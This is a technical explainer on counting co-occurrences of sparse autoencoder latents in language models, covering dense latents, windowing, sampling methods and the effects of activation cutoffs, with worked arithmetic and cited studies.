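Very few latents are enough to reach that level. If 40 latents are each active on 20% of tokens, an average of 8 are active per token, and 40 is only a quarter of a percent of 16,384. The number can be higher near the end of a model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 dense latents of one type in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. These were 20% of all dense latents in that layer, which implies a total of about 105. Since each is active on more than 10% of tokens, more than ten are active on an average token. The proportion of dense latents was stable across the middle layers and rose in the last two.

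Dense latents also slow down parallel processing. If two latents are independent and each is active on 20% of tokens, both are active on 4% of tokens, and each of those tokens adds to the same cell. Parallel processes then often have to wait for one another's atomic additions.

### A few tokens can take half of it

The number of additions for each token is the square of its number of active latents, so tokens with many active latents account for a disproportionate share of the computation. If 100 tokens each have 41 active latents, they require about 168,000 additions. If one of those tokens has 400 instead, the average L0 rises only from 41 to 44.6, but the total rises to about 326,000 additions, 49% of which come from that token.

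Special tokens are worth checking before a long run, especially the beginning-of-sequence token, which many models place before every text. It can distort the results as well as add computation. In a language model that reads left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the same latents are active on this first token every time.

Ten million tokens in windows of 1,024 contain about 9,766 of these markers. If two latents are both active on every marker, and each is also active on 2,000 other tokens that the other is not, counting the markers raises their Jaccard similarity from 0 to 9,766 / (11,766 + 11,766 − 9,766) = 0.71. That would put the pair among the strongest in the table.

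Clarke and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma 2 2B. They formed clusters by searching for a Jaccard similarity threshold at which the largest cluster had at most 200 latents. Activations on the beginning-of-sequence token linked so many latents so strongly that the resulting threshold was very high. They fixed this by ignoring activations on beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when counting how often each latent and each pair of latents was active. GPT-2 small didn't need this correction because its SAEs were trained without the beginning-of-sequence token.

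If the table already exists, a program can remove the start marker's counts without a second pass over the text. It runs the model once on the marker alone, lists the active latents, and subtracts the number of stretches of text from every cell whose two latents are both on that list, including the diagonal cells. It must also subtract this number from the total token count, which lift and correlation use. Removing the counts from end and padding tokens still requires a second pass, because their vectors depend on the text before them.

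### What a window does to the number of active latents

Counting co-occurrence by token can miss latents that belong to the same subject but respond to different words, so Li and colleagues counted over blocks of 256 tokens. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, or at most four blocks per document and 200,000 blocks in total. A latent counted as present in a block if its activation exceeded 1 on any token.

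A block's active latents are the union of the active latents on its tokens. If a latent has density p and its activations are independent from token to token, the chance that it appears at least once in a window of w tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^w

The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Density by token | Sentence of 25 tokens | Block of 256 tokens | Document of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 18% |
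| 0.1% | 2.5% | 23% | 86% |
| 1% | 22% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Real activations cluster. For example, a latent for tennis is active many times in an article about tennis and rarely elsewhere. This clustering makes the actual figures lower, but the union of active latents is still large. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* notes that a single sentence can activate thousands of latents across a model's layers.

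For the SAE of Li and colleagues, a 256-token block can activate at most 256 × 41 ≈ 10,500 distinct latents. If it activates 2,000, counting the block as a whole adds to 2,000² = 4 million cells. Counting its tokens one by one takes 256 × 1,681 ≈ 430,000 additions, about a ninth as many. The next table compares both methods on the same 51.2 million tokens, using the H100 rates from the section on sparse products (30 billion scattered additions or 300 trillion dense multiply-adds a second).

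| Unit | Rows | Active latents per row | Density | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 51.2 million | 41 | 0.25% | 3 s | 46 s |
| Block of 256 tokens | 200,000 | 2,000 (assumed) | 12% | 27 s | 0.2 s |

Long text windows make the dense method faster than the sparse one. The sparse method slows down because each row has far more pairs of active latents to count. The dense method speeds up because there are 1/256 as many rows, and its time per row doesn't depend on how many latents are active. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the whole matrix of 200,000 blocks takes 6.6 GB, so it fits in the card's memory.

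The break-even density was about 1%, or 164 latents in an SAE of this width. Four tokens with no active latents in common would reach it. Dense multiplication is therefore the natural choice for blocks and documents with a small SAE, and possibly for sentences too. With 131,072 latents, break-even is about 1,300 active latents per window, so the sparse method may still be faster for a short sentence. In either case, running Gemma 2 2B on the text takes at least five minutes at the same rate, much longer than the counting.

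### How windows fill the table

Longer windows also make chance meetings more common. If two rare latents with densities p_i and p_j are independent, they share about T·p_i·p_j tokens by chance. With windows of w tokens there are T/w rows, and the latents appear in about w·p_i and w·p_j of them, so the expected number of shared windows is

(T / w) · (w·p_i) · (w·p_j) = w · T·p_i·p_j

A window of 256 tokens multiplies chance co-occurrences by up to 256. If two unrelated latents are each active on 100 of 10 million tokens, they have about a 0.1% chance of ever sharing a token but more than a 20% chance of ever sharing a window. Many cells that would be zero in a table of token counts are therefore nonzero in a table of window counts, and a small count in them is very weak evidence that the latents are related.

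Co-occurrence counts for dense latents lose most of their information. A latent with a density of 10% would appear in practically every block if its activations were independent, so its count with any other latent would equal the other latent's frequency.

A program can't derive window counts from the table of token counts. If the two tokens of a window have active latents {A, B} and {A, B}, the pair A and B co-occurs on two tokens but in only one window. If they have {A} and {B}, the pair co-occurs on no token but still in one window. The program has to go back to the stored activations, merge the lists of active latents for each window's tokens, and remove duplicates before counting.

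Fixed blocks of w tokens also separate some nearby activations. Two activations d tokens apart fall in different blocks with probability d/w, if d is less than w. Blocks of 256 tokens separate 4% of pairs that are 10 tokens apart and half of those 128 tokens apart.

### Choosing between sentences, blocks and documents

Sentences and paragraphs follow the structure of the text, so they avoid arbitrary boundaries. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* records which latents are present in each sentence of a biology textbook, excluding special tokens. It then marks a latent as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if the latent is present in any sentence within that unit. One pass through the model covers all four window sizes, and each size has its own table of counts.

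The resulting graphs matched the book's chapters and subchapters best when the unit was a sentence or a paragraph. This suggests very long windows blur related subjects together. But the evidence comes from one textbook and from latents already selected for their relevance to biology, and Li and colleagues still found their code and mathematics group using blocks of 256 tokens, with each of their five similarity measures. Of these measures, the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of binary data, agreed best with the directions of the latents.

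In one test of document counts, Jiang and colleagues added ten Croatian texts full of emojis to 990 ordinary documents and recovered the link between Croatian and emojis. Counting by token would probably miss this link because the words and the emojis are different tokens.

Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed share of documents with the share expected by chance:

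NPMI = ln[P_ij / (P_i · P_j)] / (−ln P_ij)

P_i is the share of documents that contain latent i, and P_ij is the share that contain both i and j. NPMI is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only appear together. If two latents each appear in 80 of 5,000 documents and appear together in 60, their NPMI is ln(46.9) / 4.42 = 0.87.

Such a high value may have a trivial cause. Two latents that are active on the same token are also active in the same document, so document counts include all token-level overlap. Jiang and colleagues found pairs that shared documents mostly because both latents activated on the same token or on consecutive ones. In these pairs, either both latents represented the same concept under different labels, or a rarer token activated both.

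They suggest filtering these pairs out. With an inverted index, a program can do this for a shortlist of pairs by intersecting each pair's posting lists three times, once as they are, once with one list shifted forward by a token, and once with it shifted back, and recording which documents contain a match. If 55 of the 60 shared documents contain a match, the association is mostly local. If only 5 do, the latents usually appear in different parts of the document, and the pair is more likely to reflect something about the text as a whole.

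### Exact remedies

For counts by token, a program can split the latents by frequency. Let D hold the columns of the binary activation matrix that belong to dense latents and S the remaining columns. The table of counts then consists of three parts, DᵀD, DᵀS and SᵀS, plus the mirror image of DᵀS. With 40 dense latents out of 16,384 and 10 million tokens, the parts need different treatment:

- **Dense with dense (DᵀD).** There are only 780 distinct pairs. Intersecting their bitmaps takes about 120 million steps, which is a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor. The bitmaps take up 50 MB.
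- **Dense with sparse (DᵀS).** This table has 40 × 16,344 cells and takes 2.6 MB at 4 bytes per count. It fits in an H100's cache, so the additions no longer have to go to main memory.
- **Sparse with sparse (SᵀS).** The usual sparse product handles these pairs, with 33² = 1,089 additions per token instead of 1,681.

Only the last part still needs scattered additions to a large table, so the count could run up to 1.5 times as fast. Splitting also removes the waits to update the most frequently updated cells. The counts don't change. The 10% limit is only a convention, so a program can put as many of the most frequent latents in the first group here as the cache allows.

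A latent that is active in more than half of the rows allows a further saving. The program lists the rows where it is inactive and subtracts:

c_ij = c_jj − (rows where j is active and i is not)

For example, latent i may be present in 190,000 of 200,000 blocks and latent j in 3,000. If 120 of those 3,000 are among the 10,000 blocks without i, the two latents co-occur in 3,000 − 120 = 2,880 blocks. The program searches the list of 10,000 blocks without i rather than the 190,000 with it.

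If both latents are common, their co-occurrence count can be computed from two lists of absences, which record the rows where each latent is inactive. The count is c_ii + c_jj − N plus the number of rows where both are inactive, where N is the total number of rows. Lists of absences help mostly when each row is a text window. When each row is a token, most dense latents are active less than half of the time, so their lists of absences are longer than their lists of activations.

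### An approximate remedy: DIMSUM

DIMSUM, the sampling method of Bosagh Zadeh and Carlsson, counts only some of the co-occurrences of frequent latents and scales the result up. It needs each latent's frequency in advance. For binary data, with n_i and n_j the number of tokens on which latents i and j are active, it works as follows:

1. On each token, the program goes through the pairs of active latents and keeps each pair with probability p_ij = min(1, γ/√(n_i n_j)). The constant γ controls the accuracy.
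2. It adds 1 to the pair's cell for every co-occurrence it keeps.
3. At the end, it divides each cell by p_ij to estimate the full count.

Setting γ to 3,000 gives these probabilities for a text of 10 million tokens:

| Pair | n_i | n_j | Probability of keeping a co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare latents | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Two latents of medium frequency | 10,200 | 10,200 | 29% |
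| One rare, one dense | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.7% |
| Two dense latents | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.12% |

Suppose the two dense latents are both active on 900,000 tokens. The program keeps about 1,100 of these co-occurrences. If it keeps 1,120, it divides by 0.001225 and estimates 914,000, which is 1.6% too high. The count for the two rare latents is exact. Taking a random 1% of the tokens instead would leave each rare latent with about 20 activations, too few for a useful count.

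The guarantee depends on cosine similarity, which for binary data is c_ij/√(n_i n_j). If ε is the lowest similarity that matters and γ is at least α/ε, then for any pair with a similarity of ε or more, the chance of underestimating it by more than a fraction δ is at most exp(−αδ²/2). The chance of overestimating it by more than a fraction δ is at most (e^δ / (1 + δ)^(1+δ))^α.

With ε = 0.1 and α = 300, γ is 3,000. For δ = 0.2, the two limits are 0.25% and 0.36%, so each estimate is within 20% of the true count with probability at least 99.4%. This applies to each pair separately, so among a million pairs close to the threshold, several thousand estimates could still be off by more than 20%.

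This guarantee does not cover pairs of a rare and a dense latent. Even if the rare latent in the table were active only when the dense one was, their cosine similarity would be just 2,000 / 63,246 = 0.03. If they co-occurred only by chance, on 400 tokens, the program would keep about 19 of those co-occurrences, and its estimate would typically be off by about a quarter. Studying such pairs requires a much larger γ or an exact method.

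DIMSUM keeps at most about γ × m × L co-occurrences, where L is the largest number of latents active on a token. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the text. With 16,384 latents and 41 active on every token, the limit is 2 billion. An exact count of distinct pairs takes 8.2 billion additions for 10 million tokens and 820 billion for a billion tokens, so DIMSUM's advantage grows from about 4-fold to about 400-fold.

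But the basic version still has to visit every pair and draw a random number for it. It mainly reduces the data sent between machines. Twitter adopted it for a daily computation on advertising data in 2014 and saw several performance measures improve by 40%.

A more efficient version first draws a random number for each active latent and considers its pairs only if the latent passes. With γ = 3,000, a latent with 2 million activations passes 3.9% of the time, so this version skips most of the work caused by dense latents. The guarantee for individual pairs still holds, according to Bosagh Zadeh and Carlsson, but the guarantee for the whole table does not. An exact count takes seconds on a single GPU, so sampling is mainly useful for very long texts spread over many machines.

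### Are dense latents an artefact?

The simplest remedy is to leave out dense latents, which avoids 35% of the additions in the example with 8 dense latents out of 41. Some researchers have doubted that dense latents are worth having in an SAE, since many are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) changes the training penalty so that fewer of them form. A reader's comment on that post objected that frequent latents might describe something the model represents on most tokens. Splitting them into rarer latents could then improve interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

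Sun and colleagues tested this with an experiment on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained an SAE and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed from the model's vectors everything that lies in the directions of those latents.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. For comparison, they repeated the procedure after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense.

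When the researchers removed the directions of dense latents, almost no new ones formed in the remaining directions, as they should have if dense latents were a by-product of training. When they removed the directions of ordinary latents instead, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

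This is good evidence that the model's vectors contain information present on a large share of tokens, but weaker evidence about any single dense latent. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points agree on the space that the frequent latents cover, but not on the latents themselves. Sun and colleagues also warn that the latents may span the right space without lining up with the features the model uses. A row of counts for one dense latent may therefore be specific to one SAE, since another SAE for the same layer could divide the same information differently.

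### Opposite pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by that of their decoder weights, and taking the highest product for each latent. Most latents with a density above 30% scored more than 0.9. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both positive and negative values, one for each sign.

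According to the workshop paper, the two latents in a pair never co-occur. If their densities are 30% and 40%, we would expect them to share 1.2 million of 10 million tokens if they were independent, but the actual count is 0. Jaccard similarity and lift are therefore also 0, just as they are for two unrelated rare latents. Correlation does reveal the connection, with a value of about −0.53.

Two latents that represent opposite signs of the same quantity never fire on the same token, but counting over long windows can make them appear to co-occur almost constantly. Over 256 tokens the quantity usually takes both signs, so both latents fire in most windows. A program can find such pairs before counting by comparing the decoder directions of the dense latents, which takes almost no time for a hundred latents.

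### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six types.

| Type | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | The subject under discussion, which differs from text to text | Amplifying the latent shifts the model's output towards that subject |
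| Nullspace | Parts of the vector with little direct effect on the next word | Removing one pair made the model's predictions more certain |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts many of these latents fairly well in early layers |
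| Principal component | The direction in which the model's vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Co-occurrence with some of these latents would be informative. For example, if a rare latent co-occurs unusually often with one that tracks the start of a sentence, the rare latent probably responds to words that open sentences.

Context-binding latents are harder to use because their meanings change between texts. In one text, a pair of them separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified each latent in such pairs and asked a language model which latent's activating passages the output resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Counts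 summed over a whole collection would mix these meanings, so counting such a latent within one document at a time makes more sense.

The six types cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Most of their analysis uses a single model, with one SAE per layer.

### Leaving them out of the analysis

Dense latents seldom affect the search for closely related rare latents, because the usual measures give low scores to pairs of a dense and a rare latent. The Jaccard similarity of a latent with a density of 0.1% and one with a density of 20% can't exceed 0.005, and the lift of any pair that includes the second latent can't exceed 5. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly for this reason, since a small group of latents in their data was active on very many tokens. Clavié and colleagues' search system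 lost little ranking quality without its most common latents, so frequent latents may add little to some tasks.

Pairs of dense latents cause more trouble because they can score high by chance. Two independent latents that are each active on 20% of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, which may be higher than that of two related rare latents. Directional measures have a similar problem. If a latent is active on 40% of tokens, it will also be active on about 40% of the tokens where an unrelated rare latent is active.

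It therefore makes sense to exclude dense latents from clusters and rankings but still count them. The split described above stores their counts in a table of a few megabytes, so researchers can answer later questions about position or word class without another run.

Frequency is also a crude way to identify irrelevant latents. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* instead compared each latent's activity in the biology textbook with its activity in history and geology textbooks, and checked whether the passages that activated it were about biology. Jiang and colleagues had a language model read the latents' labels and dropped those that concerned only grammar or formatting. Both filters can remove a rare latent for an unusual punctuation mark, whereas a limit on activation frequency would keep it.

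## What is lost when weak activations are thrown away?

Many researchers count a latent as active only when its activation exceeds a cutoff. This saves space and may remove noise, but it can also change which latents appear to be related. A cutoff that removes half of each latent's activations might remove most of the tokens two latents share, or none of them. Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, but experiments show that they carry information. It is therefore safer to store every nonzero activation and apply cutoffs during the analysis.

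### The cutoffs in use

Researchers set cutoffs in at least four ways:

- One number for every latent. Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 small "to reduce noise", and Li and colleagues used 1 for Gemma 2 2B. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how common latents are with a cutoff at the median of all positive activations in an SAE.
- A fraction of each latent's maximum. Balcells and colleagues used 20%, with maxima from 17.5 million tokens.
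- A point in each latent's own distribution. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, used the 50th percentile to study which words surround a latent's stronger activations. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which looks for latents that reveal attempts to bypass a model's safety training, tries several high percentiles, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the maximum itself. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* bases each latent's threshold on its strongest activation in each sentence, with safeguards for rare latents.
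- A threshold that reproduces a known frequency. *MetaSAEs* (2026) does this for BatchTopK SAEs.

The last method solves a different problem, which is that batching the same text differently could change the counts. Under BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* makes the counts reproducible by using 5 million tokens to find a fixed threshold for each latent that keeps it active about as often as BatchTopK did.

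### One number treats latents unequally

The size of an activation depends partly on convention. The decoder multiplies each activation by the latent's direction, so doubling the direction's length and halving the activation gives the same reconstruction. Many SAEs avoid this ambiguity by giving every direction a length of 1. But some also rescale the model's vectors before encoding them, so a cutoff of 1 can still mean different things in two SAEs.

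Balcells and colleagues found that maximum activations also varied widely between latents within one SAE in GPT-2 small. They rejected a constant cutoff because one latent might never exceed it while another almost always would.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a latent's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, in which small values are more common than large ones. The share above a cutoff c is then e^(−c/μ). The last column below assumes two latents with the same mean, whose activation strengths are independent on tokens where both are active.

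| Mean strength | Activations above 1.5 | Shared tokens on which both exceed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% |
| 20 | 93% | 86% |

Two weak latents would keep one in 400 of their co-occurrences, while two strong ones would keep most of theirs. Some latents would disappear. For example, a latent with a mean strength of 0.2 and 1,000 activations would keep fewer than one activation on average. A threshold set at the median pooled over all latents has the same drawback, because it keeps half of the SAE's activations overall but may remove nearly all of a weak latent's.

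A cutoff discards less when co-occurrence is counted over blocks of tokens, because a latent counts as present if it exceeds the cutoff on any token in the block. If half of a latent's activations exceed the cutoff and it is active on four tokens in a block, it has a 94% chance of being counted, assuming the activations are independent. The cutoff of 1 that Li and colleagues applied to blocks of 256 tokens therefore removed less than it would have in a token-by-token count.

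### A maximum is a fragile yardstick

Dividing each activation by the latent's maximum removes the difference in scale but makes the cutoff depend on a single token. It also makes the cutoff depend on the amount of data, because a larger sample usually has a larger maximum. For n activations from an exponential distribution, the expected maximum is about μ(ln n + 0.58). A cutoff at 20% of that value has these effects:

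| Activations of the latent | Expected maximum | Cutoff | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2μ | 1.0μ | 35% |
| 10,000 | 9.8μ | 2.0μ | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4μ | 2.9μ | 6% |

The same rule is therefore stricter for common latents than for rare ones, and it becomes stricter as the text grows. Doubling the text lowers the share kept by about 13%, even if the latent behaves as before.

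One outlier can cause many more activations to be discarded. A latent with 10,000 activations and a mean strength of 2 has an expected maximum of about 20 and a cutoff of about 4, so about 1,400 activations remain. If one unusual token reaches 50, the cutoff rises to 10 and only about 67 remain. The beginning-of-sequence token may produce such values. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on this token for Gemma because they had learned that Gemma's SAEs were not trained on it, and an SAE can behave unpredictably on vectors unlike its training data.

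Percentile cutoffs are less sensitive to outliers. A cutoff at the median of a latent's nonzero activations removes half of them, whatever their scale. But using the same percentile for every latent assumes that the same share of each latent's activations can be discarded, which is unlikely if some latents are much cleaner than others. The percentile is also a rough estimate for a latent with only 20 activations.

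Anyone reporting a percentile cutoff should say whether the percentile includes zeros. If a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, its 99th percentile over all tokens is zero, so a cutoff there removes nothing. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of its nonzero activations removes 99% of them.

### What a cutoff does to the count of a pair

Suppose that latents i and j are active on n_i and n_j tokens and share n_ij of them. A cutoff keeps a fraction s_i of the first latent's activations and s_j of the second's. Both latents remain active on a fraction s_ij of the shared tokens. The new lift is

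(s_ij·n_ij·T) / (s_i·n_i · s_j·n_j) = old lift × s_ij / (s_i·s_j)

Lift is therefore unchanged only when s_ij = s_i·s_j. This holds, for example, if the two latents' activation strengths are independent on the tokens where both fire, and each latent's strengths have the same distribution on those tokens as on the other tokens where it fires.

The new Jaccard similarity is

s_ij·n_ij / (s_i·n_i + s_j·n_j − s_ij·n_ij)

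It falls whenever s_ij is smaller than the average of s_i and s_j, weighted by n_i and n_j. This usually happens, because a shared token survives only if both activations exceed the cutoff.

Take n_i = 10,000, n_j = 8,000, n_ij = 4,000 and T = 1 million, with a cutoff that keeps half of each latent's activations. The result depends on how many shared tokens survive:

| Case | n_i | n_j | n_ij | Lift | Jaccard | Correlation |
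|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| s_ij = 0.25 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| s_ij = 0.1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| s_ij = 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| s_ij = 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With s_ij = 0.25, lift stays at 50, but Jaccard similarity and correlation fall by half or more. A researcher searching for pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.2 would miss this pair, even though its lift is unchanged. With s_ij = 0.1, all three measures fall because the latents tend to be weak on the tokens they share.

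The last two rows show the opposite pattern. If both latents are strong mainly when they occur together, removing their weak activations makes them look more closely related. A cutoff can therefore change how pairs rank, and s_i and s_j alone are not enough to predict the new order.

Small counts also become less reliable. If s_ij = 0.1, a pair that shares 40 tokens keeps only four of them, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

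### Keeping only the strongest latents on each token

Some programs save space by keeping only the k strongest latents on each token. This rule always drops the weakest latents, whereas overflowing slots can drop any latent. But with this rule, whether a latent is counted depends on the other latents active on that token. If k is 64, a latent with an activation of 3 is counted on a token with 40 active latents but not on one where 64 others are stronger.

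If a token has 500 active latents and the program keeps only the strongest 64, the number of pairs falls from 124,750 to 2,016, or 1.6% of the original count. A token with 60 active latents loses no pairs. Almost all the lost co-occurrences therefore come from the tokens with the most active latents, which are also the tokens where most co-occurrences happen.

Suppose that 10% of tokens have 500 active latents and the rest have 50. Keeping only the 64 strongest activations on each token preserves 54% of all activations. If activations were lost independently of one another, about 29% of co-occurrences would survive. Just under 10% survive, because 92% of co-occurrences were on the tokens with 500 active latents. Across all pairs, the remaining co-occurrence is about a third of what the surviving activation frequencies would suggest. But if a pair co-occurs only on tokens with 50 active latents,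 it keeps all its co-occurrences while its latents lose activations elsewhere, so its lift rises.

A TopK SAE already keeps only the k strongest latents, and its training adapts to this, so storing all k loses nothing further. But competition for those k places still affects the co-occurrence counts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun with those active after they added an adjective. Ideally, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They point out that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents can't do this, because each new latent must displace another. Two latents for compatible properties may therefore co-occur less often than the properties do.

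Thresholds specific to each latent, like those in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs*, avoid this competition.

### A store of top examples can't supply counts

Tools for interpreting SAEs often keep only the passages that activate each latent most strongly. These passages help explain the latent, but they aren't a random sample of its activations.

In the example above, the two latents share 4,000 tokens. Suppose a store keeps the top 20 tokens for each. If strength were unrelated to co-occurrence, a shared token would have a 20 in 10,000 chance of being in the first list and a 20 in 8,000 chance of being in the second. The expected overlap would be 4,000 × 0.002 × 0.0025 = 0.02 tokens, so the lists would almost always share no tokens, despite a lift of 50. If the latents tend to be strong together, the overlap could be much larger. No fixed factor can convert the overlap into a co-occurrence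 count, because the chance that a shared token enters both lists differs from pair to pair.

A researcher also can't infer the missing activations from what the examples have in common. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably latents respond to text that resembles their examples. They gave a language model 15 activating passages for each latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

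Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The quality of the new passages therefore does not explain the failures. A latent whose top examples all mention watermelons may fail to activate on many other mentions of watermelons, and measuring how often this happens requires a complete record of its activations.

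### Are weak activations noise?

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether people and language models could recognise a pattern in weak activations. Each latent's activations were sorted into ten groups by strength. An evaluator saw four passages from one group and one that did not activate the latent, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

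The human evaluators, the researchers themselves, averaged 65% accuracy on 56 latents and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models also did worse on weak activations but remained well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy exceeded 75% even in the weakest groups. These latents come from TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token, so even their weakest activations were among the top 32 for a token. The results may not hold for a ReLU SAE, which can have many more activations close to zero.

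In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. When four were from the strongest group and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If latents switched on and off with a single meaning, strong and weak passages would look alike and the model would have to guess. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents don't work this way. But when one strong passage was placed among weak ones, the model did worse than chance, at about 13%, so the results don't support a simple scale of intensity either.

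Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on a latent's strongest examples were concise and specific but worked poorly for identifying its weaker activations. Explanations based on examples from the whole range covered more of the activations but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A latent's label may therefore describe only the activations above a high cutoff.

There is also evidence that a small change in the model's vector can turn a latent on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. A latent needed only about 6% to 15% of the strongest encoder value on the token to become active, and the strongest excluded latent was usually very close to that level. When Li set one active latent in the earlier layer to zero, the set of active latents in the next layer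 changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening the latent by 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

Some of these switches seem to matter little to the model. In a test of whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, Li predicted how removing a latent would affect the output. A method that correctly predicted most of the switches had an error of 0.285, almost twice the 0.146 error of a method that left them out. The newly active latents accounted for only 8% of the effect on the output. This supports the view that activations near the threshold partly reflect how the SAE selects latents.

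But another of Li's experiments suggests that useful information lies below the threshold. Li trained several SAEs from different random starting points and measured how strongly each latent in one layer influenced those in the next. Li could reconstruct one SAE's influences from another's with a score of 0.85 out of 1. When the second SAE was restricted to its own active latents, the score fell to 0.47. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the threshold recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

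A latent that is active in one SAE may thus correspond to latents that fall just below the threshold in another. But a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,600, roughly 50 times the number of active ones, so the information is spread across many latents. Storing a few extra latents per token would probably capture only a small part of it.

### When relative strength carries the meaning

The best reason to keep weak activations comes from Clarke and colleagues' study of co-occurrence. They examined SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, in seven widths from 768 to 49,152 latents, and SAEs for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the latents into clusters by their binary co-occurrence counts, found text that activated each cluster, and mapped the activation strengths with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

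One Gemma cluster responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A latent for "one of" is active throughout, and others for "some of" and "all of" modify it. The text tends to contain a phrase like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and a phrase more like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. A binary count adds 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A high cutoff may remove the weaker latent, so that the co-occurrence isn't counted at all.

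Other clusters distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. In GPT-2 small, separate latents respond to "how" in a question and "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". On harder-to-classify phrases, activation is split between the two. A similar Gemma cluster separates kinds of possessors before an apostrophe, and as one latent weakens, another strengthens at a roughly steady rate.

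Cutoffs are especially harmful to this sort of relationship. Suppose two latents' activations always sum to 10, with each latent's activation spread evenly between 0 and 10. A cutoff of 2, or 20% of the maximum, keeps 80% of each latent's activations but only 60% of their shared tokens. A cutoff of 5 keeps half of each latent's activations and none of their shared tokens, so two latents that were almost always active together appear never to co-occur.

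Weak activations can also represent less typical forms of a single concept. GPT-2's latent for Friday activates more strongly on "Friday" than on "Fri", so a rising cutoff is likely to remove the abbreviation first. In a Gemma cluster for number words, the strengths of two latents track the size of the number, so a cutoff would discard one end of that scale.

These findings are only limited evidence against cutoffs. Clarke and colleagues found the GPT-2 clusters using a cutoff of 1.5, so a modest cutoff doesn't necessarily hide a mixture. They also found that most latents could be understood individually, and that co-occurrence became rarer as SAEs grew wider. A similar cluster for quantities separated the categories more clearly in a sparser Gemma SAE, which averaged 22 active latents per token instead of 80. Some mixtures may therefore depend on the SAE as well as the language model.

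### Counting strengths instead of presence

Strength-weighted counts, the entries of XᵀX, reduce the influence of weak activations without removing them. If two latents both activate at a tenth of their usual strength, their product is a hundredth of its usual value. Pearson correlation is based on such products and doesn't change when a latent is rescaled, so it can compare strong and weak latents without a cutoff.

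The drawback is that a few strong tokens can dominate the result. Suppose two latents both activate at strength 10 on four tokens and at strength 1 on 100 others. The four strong tokens contribute 400 to the sum of products and the others contribute 100, so about 4% of the shared tokens supply 80% of the total. A single repeated passage could produce this pattern.

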